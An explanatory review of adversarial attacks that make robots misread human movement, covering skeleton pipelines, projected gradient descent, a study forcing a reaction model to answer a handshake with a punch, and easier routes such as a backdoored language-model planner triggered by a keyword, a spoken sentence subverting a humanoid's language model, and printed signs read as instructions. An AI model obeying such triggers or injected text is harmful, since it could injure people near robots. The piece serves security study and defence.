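# Adversarial attacks that make robots misread human intent

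## How robots read human movement and how that reading can be attacked

A socially aware robot adjusts its behaviour to what it infers about the people near it. A reception robot greets a visitor who walks up to it and stays quiet when someone walks past; a humanoid in a care home puts out its arm when a resident offers a hand. The robot draws these inferences from movement, usually with a machine-learning model, a program whose internal numbers (its parameters) engineers fit to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand. It is well documented that a small change to the input, computed to mislead such a model, can make it err. Researchers have mostly studied these changes, known as adversarial perturbations, on photographs, but since about 2019 they have also applied them to recorded human movement. *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021) applied them to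 models that compute a response to another person, and made a computed figure answer a handshake with a punch.

### From a raised hand to a motor command

When a visitor raises a hand to a humanoid robot, a colour camera records the scene. Many robots add a depth sensor, which measures the distance to each point in view, and some use radar, which measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves. A person detector draws a rectangle round each human figure in the image, and a pose estimator (itself a trained neural network) marks joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists inside the rectangle. These marks are two-dimensional, so the software looks up the depth at each one. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) describes this step for a manufacturing robot, where OpenPose or MediaPipe, two common pose estimators, finds the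 hand in the colour image and the matching depth readings place it in space. Repeating this for every joint in every frame produces a skeleton sequence, which records movement as the changing 3D positions of the body's joints.

Skeleton sequences are noisy. Joints disappear behind a torso, or jump half a metre and back. *MIRROR* (2026), a system that lets a humanoid copy a human demonstrator, uses a filter to handle stray points before they reach the controller and measures each joint relative to the demonstrator's body. Viewing angle also matters. *Learning Multimodal Latent Dynamics for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), which studied handshakes and fist bumps with the humanoid robot Pepper, tracked the upper body 30 times a second. It found older recordings, filmed from the side, hard to train on because one part of the body hid another.

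Robots differ in how they use human movement to generate their own. The handshake robot in *Learning Interactive Behaviors for Musculoskeletal Robots Using Bayesian Interaction Primitives* (2019) generated its arm movement from only the position of its partner's hand, three numbers per frame. If the partner's arm stayed still, the robot did not engage. *SymBridge* (2025) works with whole skeletons. Its model computes the robot's next ten frames from the past ten frames of the human's movement, the past ten of the robot's, and a typed command such as "Handshake". The simulated robot body receives only the first of these new frames. That frame also becomes part of the robot's past movement when the model computes again, so an error in it can carry into later frames. Because a human specifies the kind of interaction in the command, there is less for the model to misread.

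A controller then converts the chosen posture into motor commands, and the robot's hand moves.

Some robots respond to people without first estimating a skeleton. Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to shake hands, hug, high-five, link arms and pat a partner on the back, using a network that turns depth images and the robot's own joint readings directly into movement commands. They avoided pose estimators because these fail at touching distance, where the partner fills the camera's view or falls partly outside it. When the team replaced the depth input with a pose estimator in simulation, the robot's ability to make the right contact collapsed. A separate vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) looks at the scene and picks which of the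 five skills to run. This robot therefore uses different models to interpret intent and to control the arm, and neither takes skeleton data as input. Most of the attack research below assumes skeleton data is available, which limits how far its results apply to designs like this one.

### What "intent" means on a robot

*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) defines intent as the underlying variables that help explain and predict a partner's future movements and forces. At the lowest level, intent may be just the path a hand is about to take. At a higher level it may be a goal, such as stopping or handing something over, and above that a plan or a preference. A robot has to infer all of these from what it can observe. The same movement can serve different goals, as Cardona and colleagues point out, so joint data alone cannot establish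 which goal a person has.

*Real-Time Human-Robot Interaction Intent Detection Using RGB-based Pose and Emotion Cues* (Mohsen and Safa, 2025) describes a detector that ran on a robot head called MIRA. It needs one ordinary colour camera and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. For each frame, a pose estimator (YOLOv8-pose) returns 17 body points, each with a horizontal position, a vertical position and a confidence value, for a total of 51 numbers. A second program rates the face on seven emotions, bringing the total to 58. The body points resemble a skeleton sequence but have no depth. The model takes a window of 15 frames and outputs a probability that the person wants to interact. To classify the whole window as showing intent to interact, the system requires the probability to stay above a threshold for at least seven frames in a row.

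In one 22-second trial, the probability started at 0.05, rose to 0.48 over the first 7.5 seconds as a participant approached, and peaked at 0.85 at 14.5 seconds, when the participant faced the robot. The display turned green and the robot greeted the participant. Three seconds later, the participant had turned away, the probability had fallen to 0.39, and the display returned to neutral. The predictions relied mostly on body movement; facial emotion alone predicted poorly. The detector also raised a few false alarms in live use without any attack.

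The "intent" labels in the training data came from ten participants, who carried a wireless presenter and pressed its button when they decided to engage with the robot. The model learned which postures tend to accompany a button press, which is a reasonable proxy for wanting to interact but not a direct measure of it. The labels in the larger datasets are also proxies, since a "punch" there is a punch that a volunteer performed on request. When a model "misreads intent" in this literature, its output differs from such a label or from the forecast it would have made without interference.

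### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area use "prediction" for several different computations. Their inputs and outputs separate them.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Action recognition | A skeleton sequence | One label from a fixed list, such as "kicking" or "handshaking" |
| Reaction prediction | The first party's skeleton frames so far | The movement with which the second party should answer |
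| Motion prediction | A person's past joint positions | The same person's future joint positions |
| Trajectory prediction | A person's past positions on the floor or street | The path that person will take |

*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form of action recognition, in which the network scores every label on a list and chooses the one with the highest score. The MIRA detector does much the same with two labels, "intent" and "no intent". For reaction prediction, Koren and colleagues write $f(x_1, \dots, x_t) = y_t$, where $x_1$ to $x_t$ are the actor's skeletons up to the present frame and $y_t$ is the skeleton the responder should adopt now. The model outputs coordinates that look like someone shaking hands, for example, rather than the label "handshake". Motion prediction concerns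 only one person. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction*, a recurrent network forecasts the next few positions of a worker's hand, and a planner uses the forecast to keep the robot arm clear of it.

The definition of a successful attack depends on the kind of output. A recognition model's label either changes or it doesn't. In the other three tasks, almost any change to the input shifts the output a little, so researchers have to choose how large a shift counts as an error, and the success rate they report depends on that threshold.

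### The recordings behind the models

Attack papers repeatedly use two datasets, both recorded with Microsoft's Kinect, a depth camera first sold for video games. The smaller, the SBU Kinect Interaction Dataset, contains about 300 recordings of seven participants performing eight two-person interactions (approaching, departing, kicking, punching, pushing, hugging, handshaking and exchanging an object), according to Koren and colleagues. That averages fewer than 40 recordings per interaction, which is very little data for a model meant to respond to strangers. Each skeleton has 15 joints.

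*NTU RGB+D* (Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues, 2016) is far larger, with 56,880 samples from 40 people aged 10 to 35. Each skeleton has 25 joints, including the thumbs and the tips of the hands. Of the 60 action classes, 40 are daily actions such as drinking, nine concern health (sneezing, falling down), and 11 involve two people, among them punching, kicking and hugging. *NTU RGB+D 120* (2019) extends the dataset with finer movements such as snapping the fingers and keeps the 25 joints.

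Both datasets suit research on recognition but are less suited to a robot. Shahroudy and colleagues filmed indoors, with three fixed cameras between 2 and 4.5 metres from the participants, so the footage shows each interaction from outside. A robot that shakes hands takes part in the interaction and stands within arm's reach of the person, the range at which Shibata and colleagues found pose estimation failing.

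### Perturbations, budgets and one step of an attack

A recorded movement can be written as a long list of numbers, $x$. An attacker replaces it with $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the adversarial perturbation. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most the attacker may change any one number. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen wrong output. Zheng and colleagues give the example of someone kicking a person under a surveillance camera while the model outputs "drinking water". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. With only two labels, as on MIRA, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong output.

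The standard method for finding $\delta$ is projected gradient descent. Koren and colleagues use it in this form:

$$x'_{m+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x'_m - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'_m} L(x'_m, y')\right)\right)$$

$y'$ is the output the attacker wants, and the loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from it (Koren and colleagues add a term that penalises jerky movement). The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises for each coordinate in the list. The formula keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves each coordinate a fixed distance α in the opposite direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any coordinate more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range, and the procedure repeats. An untargeted attack measures the loss against the correct output and moves the coordinates to increase it. The fast gradient sign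 method, which is older and weaker, takes a single large step of this kind.

Koren and colleagues set α to 0.03 and tried budgets from 0.075 to 0.45, on a depth scale that runs from 0 to 7.8125. Suppose that in one frame of a handshake the right hand has depth 2.400, that the budget is 0.075, and that the gradient for this coordinate comes out at +1.7. The sign is positive, so a larger depth would take the output further from the target, and the attack subtracts:

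$$2.400 - 0.03 \times (+1) = 2.370$$

The permitted range is 2.325 to 2.475, so the projection leaves 2.370 unchanged. A gradient of 0.002 would have produced the same step, since only the sign matters. If the gradient stays positive, the next step gives 2.340 and the one after gives 2.310, which is outside the range, so the projection moves the hand back to 2.325. Koren and colleagues ran 400 steps, changing the depth of every joint in every frame together. At this budget, no joint moves by more than about 1 per cent of the depth scale, and the effect comes from many small changes that all push the output in the same direction.

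*Learning Social Affordance for Human-Robot Interaction* (2016) cites a tracking error of 50 to 100 millimetres per joint for the second-generation Kinect, so an attack that moves joints by 20 or 30 millimetres is smaller than the sensor's normal error. This helps an attacker who edits the data, because the edit looks like noise, but hinders one who has to perform the altered movement in front of the sensor, because noise of that size can obscure the small changes.

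Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. Zheng and colleagues justify assuming this access by arguing that recognition often runs on the device itself, so an attacker can obtain a copy and extract the parameters. A black-box attack does not need the parameters. The attacker either sends the model many inputs and studies the outputs, or trains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on that, and hopes it also works on the real one. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Suitable data for training a substitute is often public. For example, Mohsen and Safa (2025) released the pose and emotion features with their labels in *MINT-RVAE*, an earlier account of their intent detector.

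### Why a skeleton is not a small picture

A colour frame from the Kinect used for NTU RGB+D has 1920 × 1080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers. The skeleton from the same frame has 75. An attacker can spread a change across an image too thinly for anyone to see, and can alter each pixel independently of its neighbours, but can do neither with the joints of a skeleton.

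Zheng and colleagues name three limits: bones must keep their length, joint angles may change only a little, and the body may not move implausibly fast. The budget ε does not distinguish between moving the wrist 3 centimetres along the line of the forearm and moving it 3 centimetres sideways. If the forearm is 25 centimetres long, moving the wrist outward along that line lengthens it by 12 per cent, which is physically impossible. Moving the wrist sideways changes the length by less than 1 per cent and swings the forearm by about seven degrees.

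To be realistic, an attack must also limit how much it shifts a joint between frames. Projected gradient descent can raise a coordinate by the full budget in one frame and lower it by the full budget in the next. With a budget of 5 centimetres and 30 frames a second, the coordinate jumps 10 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second, which adds 3 metres per second, roughly twice walking pace. A recognition network may well accept such a sequence, since nothing in its design checks bone lengths or speeds. But no human body could perform the movement, and a person looking at the skeleton would notice.

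### Where an attacker can enter

The visitor's raised hand passes through several stages before the robot moves, and an attacker can interfere at four points.

The first place to attack is the scene in front of the sensor, where someone can stand, move or dress in a particular way, or put an object in view. This physical attack needs no access to the robot's software, but it gives the attacker less control. Projected gradient descent yields exact coordinates, which the attacker can only approximate with their body. The effect must also persist through the person detector, the pose estimator and any filter.

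Attackers can also target the sensor signal, using light or radio waves to distort what the camera, depth sensor or radar records. Errors this early can spread to many body points, unlike an attack on single joints. For example, the MIRA detector expresses each body point relative to a rectangle around the person. If the rectangle runs horizontally from pixel 200 to pixel 400, a wrist at pixel 300 gets the value 0.50. If an error moves the left edge out to pixel 180, the same wrist gets 0.55, and nearly every other horizontal position shifts too, although the person has not moved.

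Most published attacks alter the skeleton data directly. The attacker edits the joint coordinates after pose estimation and before the model receives them, so the perturbation arrives exactly as computed. This requires access to the robot's software or to the network connection that carries the data. A robot like that of Shibata and colleagues has no skeleton data stream, so the attacker would have to alter the depth images instead.

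Finally, an attacker can corrupt the training data long before any visitor arrives. The model then learns the wrong association, so no one's movement has to change on the day. Labels gathered by hand are easy to corrupt. In Mohsen and Safa's study, a participant who pressed the button at the wrong moments would have trained the detector to report interest where there was none. Their training procedure also generates artificial labeled sequences because real approaches are scarce, and such a generator could multiply the false examples along with the true ones.

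## The case for concern: an attack that makes a model answer a handshake with a punch

Attacks on action recognition change a label, which a robot needs further software to turn into movement. A reaction prediction model computes the movement itself, so an attacker who steers its output chooses the posture that a robot built on the model would try to adopt. The Adversarial Interaction Attack, which Koren and colleagues published in 2021, does this and is the most direct reason for concern. The team also presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, under the title *Adversarial Interaction Attacks* (Koren, Ma and colleagues, 2021).

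### Choosing the whole reaction

In Koren and colleagues' terms, the model receives the movement of one person, the actor, and computes the response of another, the reactor. The attacker picks a target response, which is a complete sequence of postures $Y' = (y'_1, \dots, y'_T)$, such as a punch lasting $T$ frames. The attacker then searches for an altered actor sequence $X'$ that makes the model's output resemble the target.

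This is harder than forcing a wrong label, where the attacker only has to push one score above the rest. A model that outputs coordinates has infinitely many possible outputs, and to produce a punch, the attacker must make the predicted arm draw back and then extend. Most earlier attacks on such models were designed only to cause a large error of any kind. Koren and colleagues mention one against models that interpret brain signals, which pushed a single number at least a set distance from its natural value but did not control where it ended up. Another made language models include chosen keywords in their output, in any order. Koren and colleagues present their attack as the first to replace an entire output sequence with one the attacker chose.

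They write the attacker's problem like this:

$$\min_{X'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x'_t - x_t\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|f(x'_1, \dots, x'_t) - y'_t\|_2 < \kappa$$

The sum on the left measures the change to the input by adding up the largest change to any coordinate in each frame. The sum on the right measures how far the model's output is from the target. Each posture is a point in 45 dimensions, with three coordinates for each of 15 joints, and the sum adds up the straight-line distance between output and target in every frame. The attack succeeds if this second sum stays below the tolerance κ. Some tolerance is necessary because people vary in height and can punch with either hand and facing either way, so an output can be a recognisable punch without matching the target joint for joint.

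### How the attack finds its perturbation

In practice, Koren and colleagues turn the problem round. They fix the perturbation budget ε in advance and then bring the output as close to the target as that budget allows, by minimising a loss with two parts:

$$L_{adv} = L_{spatial} + \lambda L_{temporal}$$

The spatial loss concerns the model's output:

$$L_{spatial} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \inf\left\{ \|f(x'_1, \dots, x'_t) - p_t\|_2 \;:\; \|p_t - y'_t\|_2 = \kappa / T \right\}$$

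The condition after the colon describes a sphere around the target posture, with a radius equal to one frame's share of the tolerance. The loss is the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on that sphere. If the share is 2, an output at distance 5 from the target has a loss of 3, and an output at distance 2 has a loss of zero. An output at distance 1 has a loss of 1, even though it is closer to the target, so the attack aims for the edge of the acceptable zone and uses none of its budget on matching the punch exactly.

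The temporal loss concerns the altered input, and its purpose is to keep the actor's movement smooth:

$$L_{temporal} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \|x'_t - x'_{t-1}\|_2 + \|x'_t - x'_{t+1}\|_2 \right)$$

The formula adds up the distances between each frame and its two neighbours. A joint that twitches 0.1 forward and 0.1 back moves 0.2 in total but ends up where it started, so the attack avoids twitches. The formula is less good at preventing sudden movement. Because it doesn't square the distances, it penalises a jump of 0.4 in one frame the same as four steps of 0.1.

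Koren and colleagues saw an improvement when they compared, by eye, one altered sequence made without the temporal loss and one made with it at λ = 0.1. They plotted depth against height so that the changes would show. Without the loss, the body could change position abruptly from one frame to the next, whereas with it, smaller shifts in the same direction came before any large one.

The attack starts from the unaltered recording and uses projected gradient descent on the combined loss. Each step is 0.03, so a coordinate can reach even the largest limit tested, 0.45, in 15 steps. The attack runs for 400 steps, which leaves plenty to refine which joints move, in which direction and in which frames.

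Koren and colleagues also say they used Adam, a different rule for choosing steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 to "maximize" the loss, although their equations minimise it. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess how this fits with the procedure above.

### What the two networks had learned

Koren and colleagues attacked two models, both adapted from existing networks. One is a temporal convolutional network (TCN) with ten hidden layers of 256 units, which computes each output from a stretch of past frames and never uses future ones. The other, DeepGRU, is a recurrent network by Maghoumi and LaViola (2018), which carries a running summary of the movement from frame to frame.

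DeepGRU was originally a recogniser, and it labels about 95.5 per cent of the SBU interactions correctly, according to the notes Maghoumi published with the code. Koren and colleagues replaced the part that chooses a label with a layer that outputs coordinates, so the recogniser's accuracy gives little idea of how well the altered version answers a real handshake. They report no error figure for either altered network on unattacked movement.

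The training data came from the SBU dataset, which Yun, Honorio and colleagues published in 2012 in *Two-person Interaction Detection Using Body-Pose Features and Multiple Instance Learning*. They filmed 21 pairings of seven participants in one laboratory, at 15 frames a second. In most recordings, one person acts and the other reacts. The tracking software sometimes left an arm stuck in place and did badly when two bodies overlapped, as in a hug.

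Because there was so little data, Koren and colleagues used every recording twice, once with each person as the actor, whose movements are the model's input. When the actor is the person throwing the punch, the recording teaches the model how someone responds to being punched. With the roles swapped, it teaches the model to throw a punch at someone who is being hit. The models probably learned to produce punches from these swapped recordings. Developers who trained a robot only on responses they wanted would leave these examples out. The attack accepts any target sequence, so it might still force a punch from such a model, but Koren and colleagues took their targets from the eight interactions that both networks had seen in training.

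The test set consists of four held-out pairings of the 21, or roughly 57 recordings, which give 114 input sequences when each person takes a turn as the actor. The dataset has only seven participants, so the people in the test recordings almost certainly appear in the training recordings too, with other partners.

### What the attack achieved

For each of the eight interactions, Koren and colleagues tried to make the model respond to every test movement with that interaction's reaction. They changed only depth, partly so that the changes would be easy to see. They then fed the altered sequences computed on each network into the other to test whether the attacks transferred.

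| Perturbation computed on | Tried on | Budget ε | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGRU | DeepGRU | 0.225 to 0.3 | Almost all sequences |
| TCN | TCN | 0.375 to 0.45 | Almost all sequences |
| TCN | DeepGRU | 0.375 to 0.45 | Above 80% for almost all targets |
| DeepGRU | TCN | Any tested | About 30% on average |

The white-box results are the strongest evidence for concern. Someone who has the parameters of either network can make it produce nearly any of the eight reactions they choose, whatever the actor is doing. The method needs only a model that turns one sequence of numbers into another and a gradient to follow, with nothing specific to skeletons. Koren and colleagues suggest it would work on other models of this kind.

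The attack would be much more practical if it transferred between models, because an attacker who couldn't copy a robot's model could train a substitute. Perturbations computed on the TCN, the harder network to fool, worked well on DeepGRU, but those computed on DeepGRU mostly failed on the TCN. Koren and colleagues suspect that an attack has to disturb the TCN's convolutional layers to succeed, and that an attacker can't learn about those layers from DeepGRU, which relies on recurrent units. The test also favored the attacker because both networks were trained on the same recordings, whereas an attacker with a substitute trained on SBU would face a robot trained on different data.

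Koren and colleagues illustrate the stakes with three imagined scenes, each based on a successful attack in their data.

In the handshake scene, a visitor to an interactive exhibition slowly extends a hand to a robot. The visitor's body happens to sway in a pattern that matches the perturbation, and the robot punches the visitor in the face, though nobody intended an attack. Koren and colleagues concede that such an accident is extremely unlikely, because a movement involves so many coordinates over so many frames, but they argue that it could still happen if robot workers became common worldwide.

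The punching scene reverses the roles. Intruders break into an agency guarded by robots, and the guards need to fight them. The intruders deliberately move in a way they know will make the model answer a punch with a handshake, and this friendly response keeps the guard from doing its job.

In the last scene, a railway company uses robots to check tickets in first class. A passenger who hasn't paid for the upgrade changes the model's output from "approaching" to "remaining", so the robot stays where it is. Nobody gets hurt, but the passenger has a clear motive and could profit on every journey. This attack is the easiest of the three for the attacker because the robot only has to stand still.

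### What counted as a success

All of these success rates depend on the threshold κ. Koren and colleagues argue that ordinary distance measures can't define what a punch looks like, so they asked 82 people, including computer science students and faculty, to help set it. For five of the eight reactions, each judge saw six outputs computed with budgets from 0.075 to 0.45, arranged side by side, and picked the leftmost one that seemed to perform the target reaction. The most popular choice set κ for that reaction.

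| Target reaction | Most popular budget | Judges who chose it | Answers recorded | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking | 0.15 | 71 | 82 | 93.17 |
| Handshaking | 0.225 | 44 | 78 | 79.52 |
| Departing | 0.225 | 26 | 56 | 71.77 |
| Punching | 0.075 | 58 | 82 | 52.04 |
| Pushing | 0.375 | 49 | 79 | 22.77 |

A kick can miss its target by four times as much as a push and still count as a success. If a movement lasts three seconds, or 45 frames, and all of the error is in depth, every joint in a successful kick could be about 0.53 units from its target depth in every frame. That is more than the largest change the attacker could make to the input. For a push, the figure is 0.13 units. An average over all eight reactions therefore combines results judged by different standards.

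The judges also agreed more on some actions than on others. Most agreed about the kick. For "departing", only 26 of the 82 chose the output that set the threshold, and another 26 have no recorded answer. For the handshake, 29 judges wanted a larger budget than the one that set κ, so they would presumably have rejected some outputs that the study counts as successful.

The judges also knew which reaction to look for. Someone told to find a punch may see one in an arm movement they would otherwise have called a wave. A stricter test would have shown the judges each output alone and asked what the figure was doing.

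For the three reactions that the judges never saw (approaching, hugging and exchanging an object), Koren and colleagues used the average of the five thresholds, 63.85. That is a doubtful choice for hugging. When Yun and colleagues trained classifiers on the same dataset, the classifiers confused hugging more than any other interaction, usually with pushing. The average threshold allows a computed hug to miss its target by 2.8 times as much as a computed push, so an output that passes as a hug could look much like a push.

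The total distance also grows with every frame of a recording. Yun and colleagues cut their recordings by hand, from one standing pose to the next, so the lengths presumably vary. Unless Koren and colleagues brought the sequences to a common length, which they don't mention, a short movement passes more easily than a long one.

The experiment also lacks a baseline showing how many outputs meet κ without an attack. The judges never saw an unperturbed output, and 58 of them accepted the punch at the smallest budget offered. The test movements for each target included recordings of that same interaction, for which the ordinary output may already have been close to the target.

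The weak transfer result makes this gap more worrying. A larger budget should make a working perturbation more effective, but perturbations computed on DeepGRU fooled the TCN about 30 per cent of the time at every budget. This could happen if about 30 per cent of the TCN's outputs met the threshold anyway and the perturbation added nothing. It could also happen if a small perturbation already achieved everything that transfers. Running the test at ε = 0 would distinguish between these explanations. An unattacked success rate of about 30 per cent could not account for the near-total success of the white-box attacks, or for the 80 per cent transfer from the TCN to DeepGRU.

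### How large the changes were

Koren and colleagues describe the perturbations as "small", at 2 to 5 per cent of the natural input. The percentages come from dividing ε by 7.8125, the top of the depth scale. By that measure, the attack needed perturbations of 2.9 to 3.8 per cent to succeed almost every time on DeepGRU, and 4.8 to 5.8 per cent on the TCN. But the depth scale covers the space in front of the camera, and a person fills only a little of it, so a change of 3 per cent of the scale can be large relative to the size of an arm.

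Centimetres would be a better measure, and researchers who combine SBU with other datasets need a common unit. *One for All* (2026), which trains a single model on skeletons from different sensors, converts all coordinates to metres where necessary. Koren and colleagues give no conversion for their budgets, so any figure in centimetres depends on an assumption about how much space the scale covers.

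| If the full depth scale covers | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.225 | ε = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 metres | 4 cm | 13 cm | 26 cm |
| 10 metres | 10 cm | 29 cm | 58 cm |

The shorter distance is the furthest that Shahroudy and colleagues placed participants from a Kinect when they recorded NTU RGB+D. Even at that distance, the budgets that gave near-total success let every joint move further than the 5 to 10 centimetres of tracking error cited for the second-generation Kinect. Only the smallest budget would stay within that error at both distances. The attack is therefore less subtle than its percentages make it seem, and would be hard to pass off as sensor noise.

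Koren and colleagues require a successful attack to leave the actor's movement looking natural enough to escape detection, but they didn't test whether people would notice the changes. Their 82 judges rated only the reactor's movement. They also left out the anatomical constraints that earlier skeleton attacks had used, so their attack can change the length of the actor's bones.

Koren and colleagues describe the depth-only attack as a stricter version of the problem, so its success should carry over to an attack on all three coordinates. This is mathematically correct, because an attacker who can change three coordinates can choose to leave two alone. But it gives little indication of how small the changes in a full attack would be. The horizontal and vertical coordinates run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.225 would let a joint move by nearly a quarter of the image's width or height.

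### From an edited recording to a live encounter

In all three scenes, people fool a robot by the way they move. Koren and colleagues instead edited stored coordinates and drew the resulting figures on a screen. Their experiments involved no robot, controller or person moving in front of a sensor, so they did not test whether a robot could deliver the punch.

Physically performing the perturbation would be far harder than editing it into the data. A three-second movement has 675 depth values, one for each of 15 joints in each of 45 frames, and the intruder in the punching scene would have to reproduce that pattern while throwing a convincing punch. The experiments never added inaccuracy to the perturbation, so the amount the attack can tolerate is unknown.

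An attacker who edits the data on its way to the model avoids this difficulty but faces a timing problem. The search works on the complete movement and goes over all the frames 400 times. In a live encounter at 15 frames a second, the attacker has about 67 milliseconds to alter each frame before the next one arrives, and has to alter the opening frames of a handshake without knowing how the visitor will finish it. The attacker could instead prepare one perturbation in advance and add it to any handshake. Koren and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each recording, so their results don't show whether a prepared one would work.

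The recorded actor also can't respond to the model. In the handshake example, the person keeps offering a hand while the computed figure punches. A real visitor who saw a fist coming would flinch or step back, and the model would receive that movement in its next frames. The movement might shift the output away from the attack's target, or it might make matters worse, since the swapped recordings had trained both networks to throw a punch at someone who was being hit.

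## The case for doubt: easier attacks, ordinary errors and safety that does not depend on intent

Koren and colleagues made a figure on a screen throw a punch. In December 2025, Shipei Qu, a researcher at the security firm Darknavy, made a real humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree swing its fist at someone, without having to fool any model of human movement. Qiao (2025) describes the demonstration in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its controller. Then, on Qu's command, it rushed at a reporter.

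An attacker who can do that seems to have little reason to compute a perturbation. This is one reason to doubt that adversarial movement deserves priority. Another is that robots often misread people when nobody is attacking them. Safety engineers can also object that a robot able to hurt someone by misjudging them is a bad design, whoever caused the misjudgement.

### Easier ways to take over a robot

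Qu's colleague Xu Zikai told Qiao that attackers follow the "barrel principle": a robot is only as secure as its weakest part, just as a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. For now the weakest part seems to be ordinary computer security. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that Unitree often shipped its four-legged robots with remote login and low-level control available because this made debugging easier. Makers of mature products such as cars usually turn these functions off.

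Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a wireless flaw that gives an attacker complete control of several Unitree models, including two humanoids. An infected robot can infect others within radio range. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of, and the weaknesses were still there in September 2025.

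Attackers can also use speech. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk given with Xu and Xuangan Xiao at a hacker congress in Hamburg, Qu reported that a single spoken or typed sentence could subvert the language model on a Unitree humanoid and give the team full control of its computer. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this attack could reach any Unitree robot connected to the internet. heise's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, adds that the team made a robot punch a test dummy in response to a codeword. The punches relied on control software that the researchers had altered, so they don't show that one sentence can make an unmodified robot hit someone. Unitree said that only its next generation of hardware would fix a separate radio flaw. By the researchers' count, the company had already sold more than 50,000 of the affected model.

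An attacker can also interfere before the robot reaches its owner. Many service robots pass a request such as "make coffee" to a language-model planner, which returns a list of steps. In *MuTRAP* (2025), a Binghamton University study presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted a backdoor in such a planner. The planner behaved normally until a request contained a trigger word, then returned a harmful plan. In a simulated household, one trigger produced a plan to cut a person's hand every time. The team also tried the attack on a real robot in a laboratory. According to Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, the robot turned from a plastic fruit to a model hand.

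In the Binghamton paper, the backdoor sits in a small set of extra parameters that adapt the language model to the robot's job. The main model stays clean, although Popular Science described it as compromised. The attacker therefore needs no access to the robot or to the server that hosts the model, but must supply the training data or carry out the tuning, which is much harder than talking to a robot.

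Printed signs require even less access. *SoK*, a systematic review of robot security by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an attack called CHAI. It puts misleading text in the camera's view, and the robot's vision-language model reads the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the system, but the sign must be visible, well placed and at a workable angle.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Furthest result described |
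|---|---|---|
| Radio link | To be within range | Complete control of the robot |
| Spoken or typed sentence | To address the robot | Full control of its computer |
| Backdoored planner | To supply training data or do the tuning | Laboratory robot "cuts" a model hand |
| Printed sign | To place text in view | Text redirects the robot's decisions |
| Edited skeleton data | The model's parameters and access to the data | Figure on a screen throws a punch |

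The last row is weaker than it looks. Someone who can edit a robot's skeleton data while it runs has already broken into its software or its network connection, and may well be able to command the motors directly. Editing the skeleton makes sense mainly if the attacker can reach only that connection or wants the incident to look like an ordinary error.

The review by Gong and colleagues gives some idea of where researchers have looked, though it doesn't rank attacks by danger or ease. It covers 96 papers on robots built around foundation models (large, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). Its tables list 44 studies of attacks, five of which target the robot's perception. None of the five is meant to change how a robot interprets human movement. The closest is FlyTrap, which uses an adversarial umbrella to draw a drone closer to the person it is following. Prediction of human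 intention appears only in work on keeping workers' motion data private.

This is weak evidence that attacks on perceived movement are unimportant. Koren and colleagues and others have mostly attacked small, specialised networks, which a review of foundation-model robots would largely leave out. A count of papers also reflects researchers' interests, which may differ from what criminals find useful. The level of access each attack needs is more informative. Of the 23 attacks on foundation models themselves, 12 need no knowledge of the model's internals, whereas Koren and colleagues needed the model's parameters for the near-total success they reported.

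The main reply is that manufacturers can close the digital routes, for example by encrypting a radio link or disabling remote login, but they can't close the sensor route because a robot that works with people has to keep watching them. Xu himself argued for protecting models, systems, hardware and development together. As manufacturers repair the weakest part, another becomes the weakest, and Unitree did set up a security department in 2025.

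This reply is weaker than it appears, because speech and printed signs also arrive through sensors, and both are easier to produce than a precisely altered handshake. Adversarial movement matters most for robots, or parts of robots, that take no instructions in words. The MIRA intent detector, for example, has no language model that a spoken sentence or a sign could hijack.

### Misreading people without an attacker

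Mohsen and Safa, who built that detector, worked on the problems of ambiguous body language, scarce examples and changes of camera and setting. Their results suggest how much goes wrong even without an attacker. They tested the detector on recordings from a library, a corridor and a cafeteria, and scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on people who wanted to interact and people who did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The cafeteria scenes had two people in view, and the networks' training data included no such scenes.

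| Network design | Synthetic examples in training | Library and corridor | Unseen cafeteria scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 0.905 | 0.869 |
| Transformer | No | 0.908 | 0.824 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.882 | 0.810 |
| LSTM | No | 0.880 | 0.567 |

The bottom row is the most worrying. A detector that looked respectable in one set of rooms was barely better than guessing in another, though only the setting and the number of people had changed. The library and corridor scores may also be too high. In one paper, Mohsen and Safa kept each participant's recordings together, so the network was tested on people it had not seen in training. In the other, which reports the same scores, they only kept each recording whole, so the same person could appear in both training and testing.

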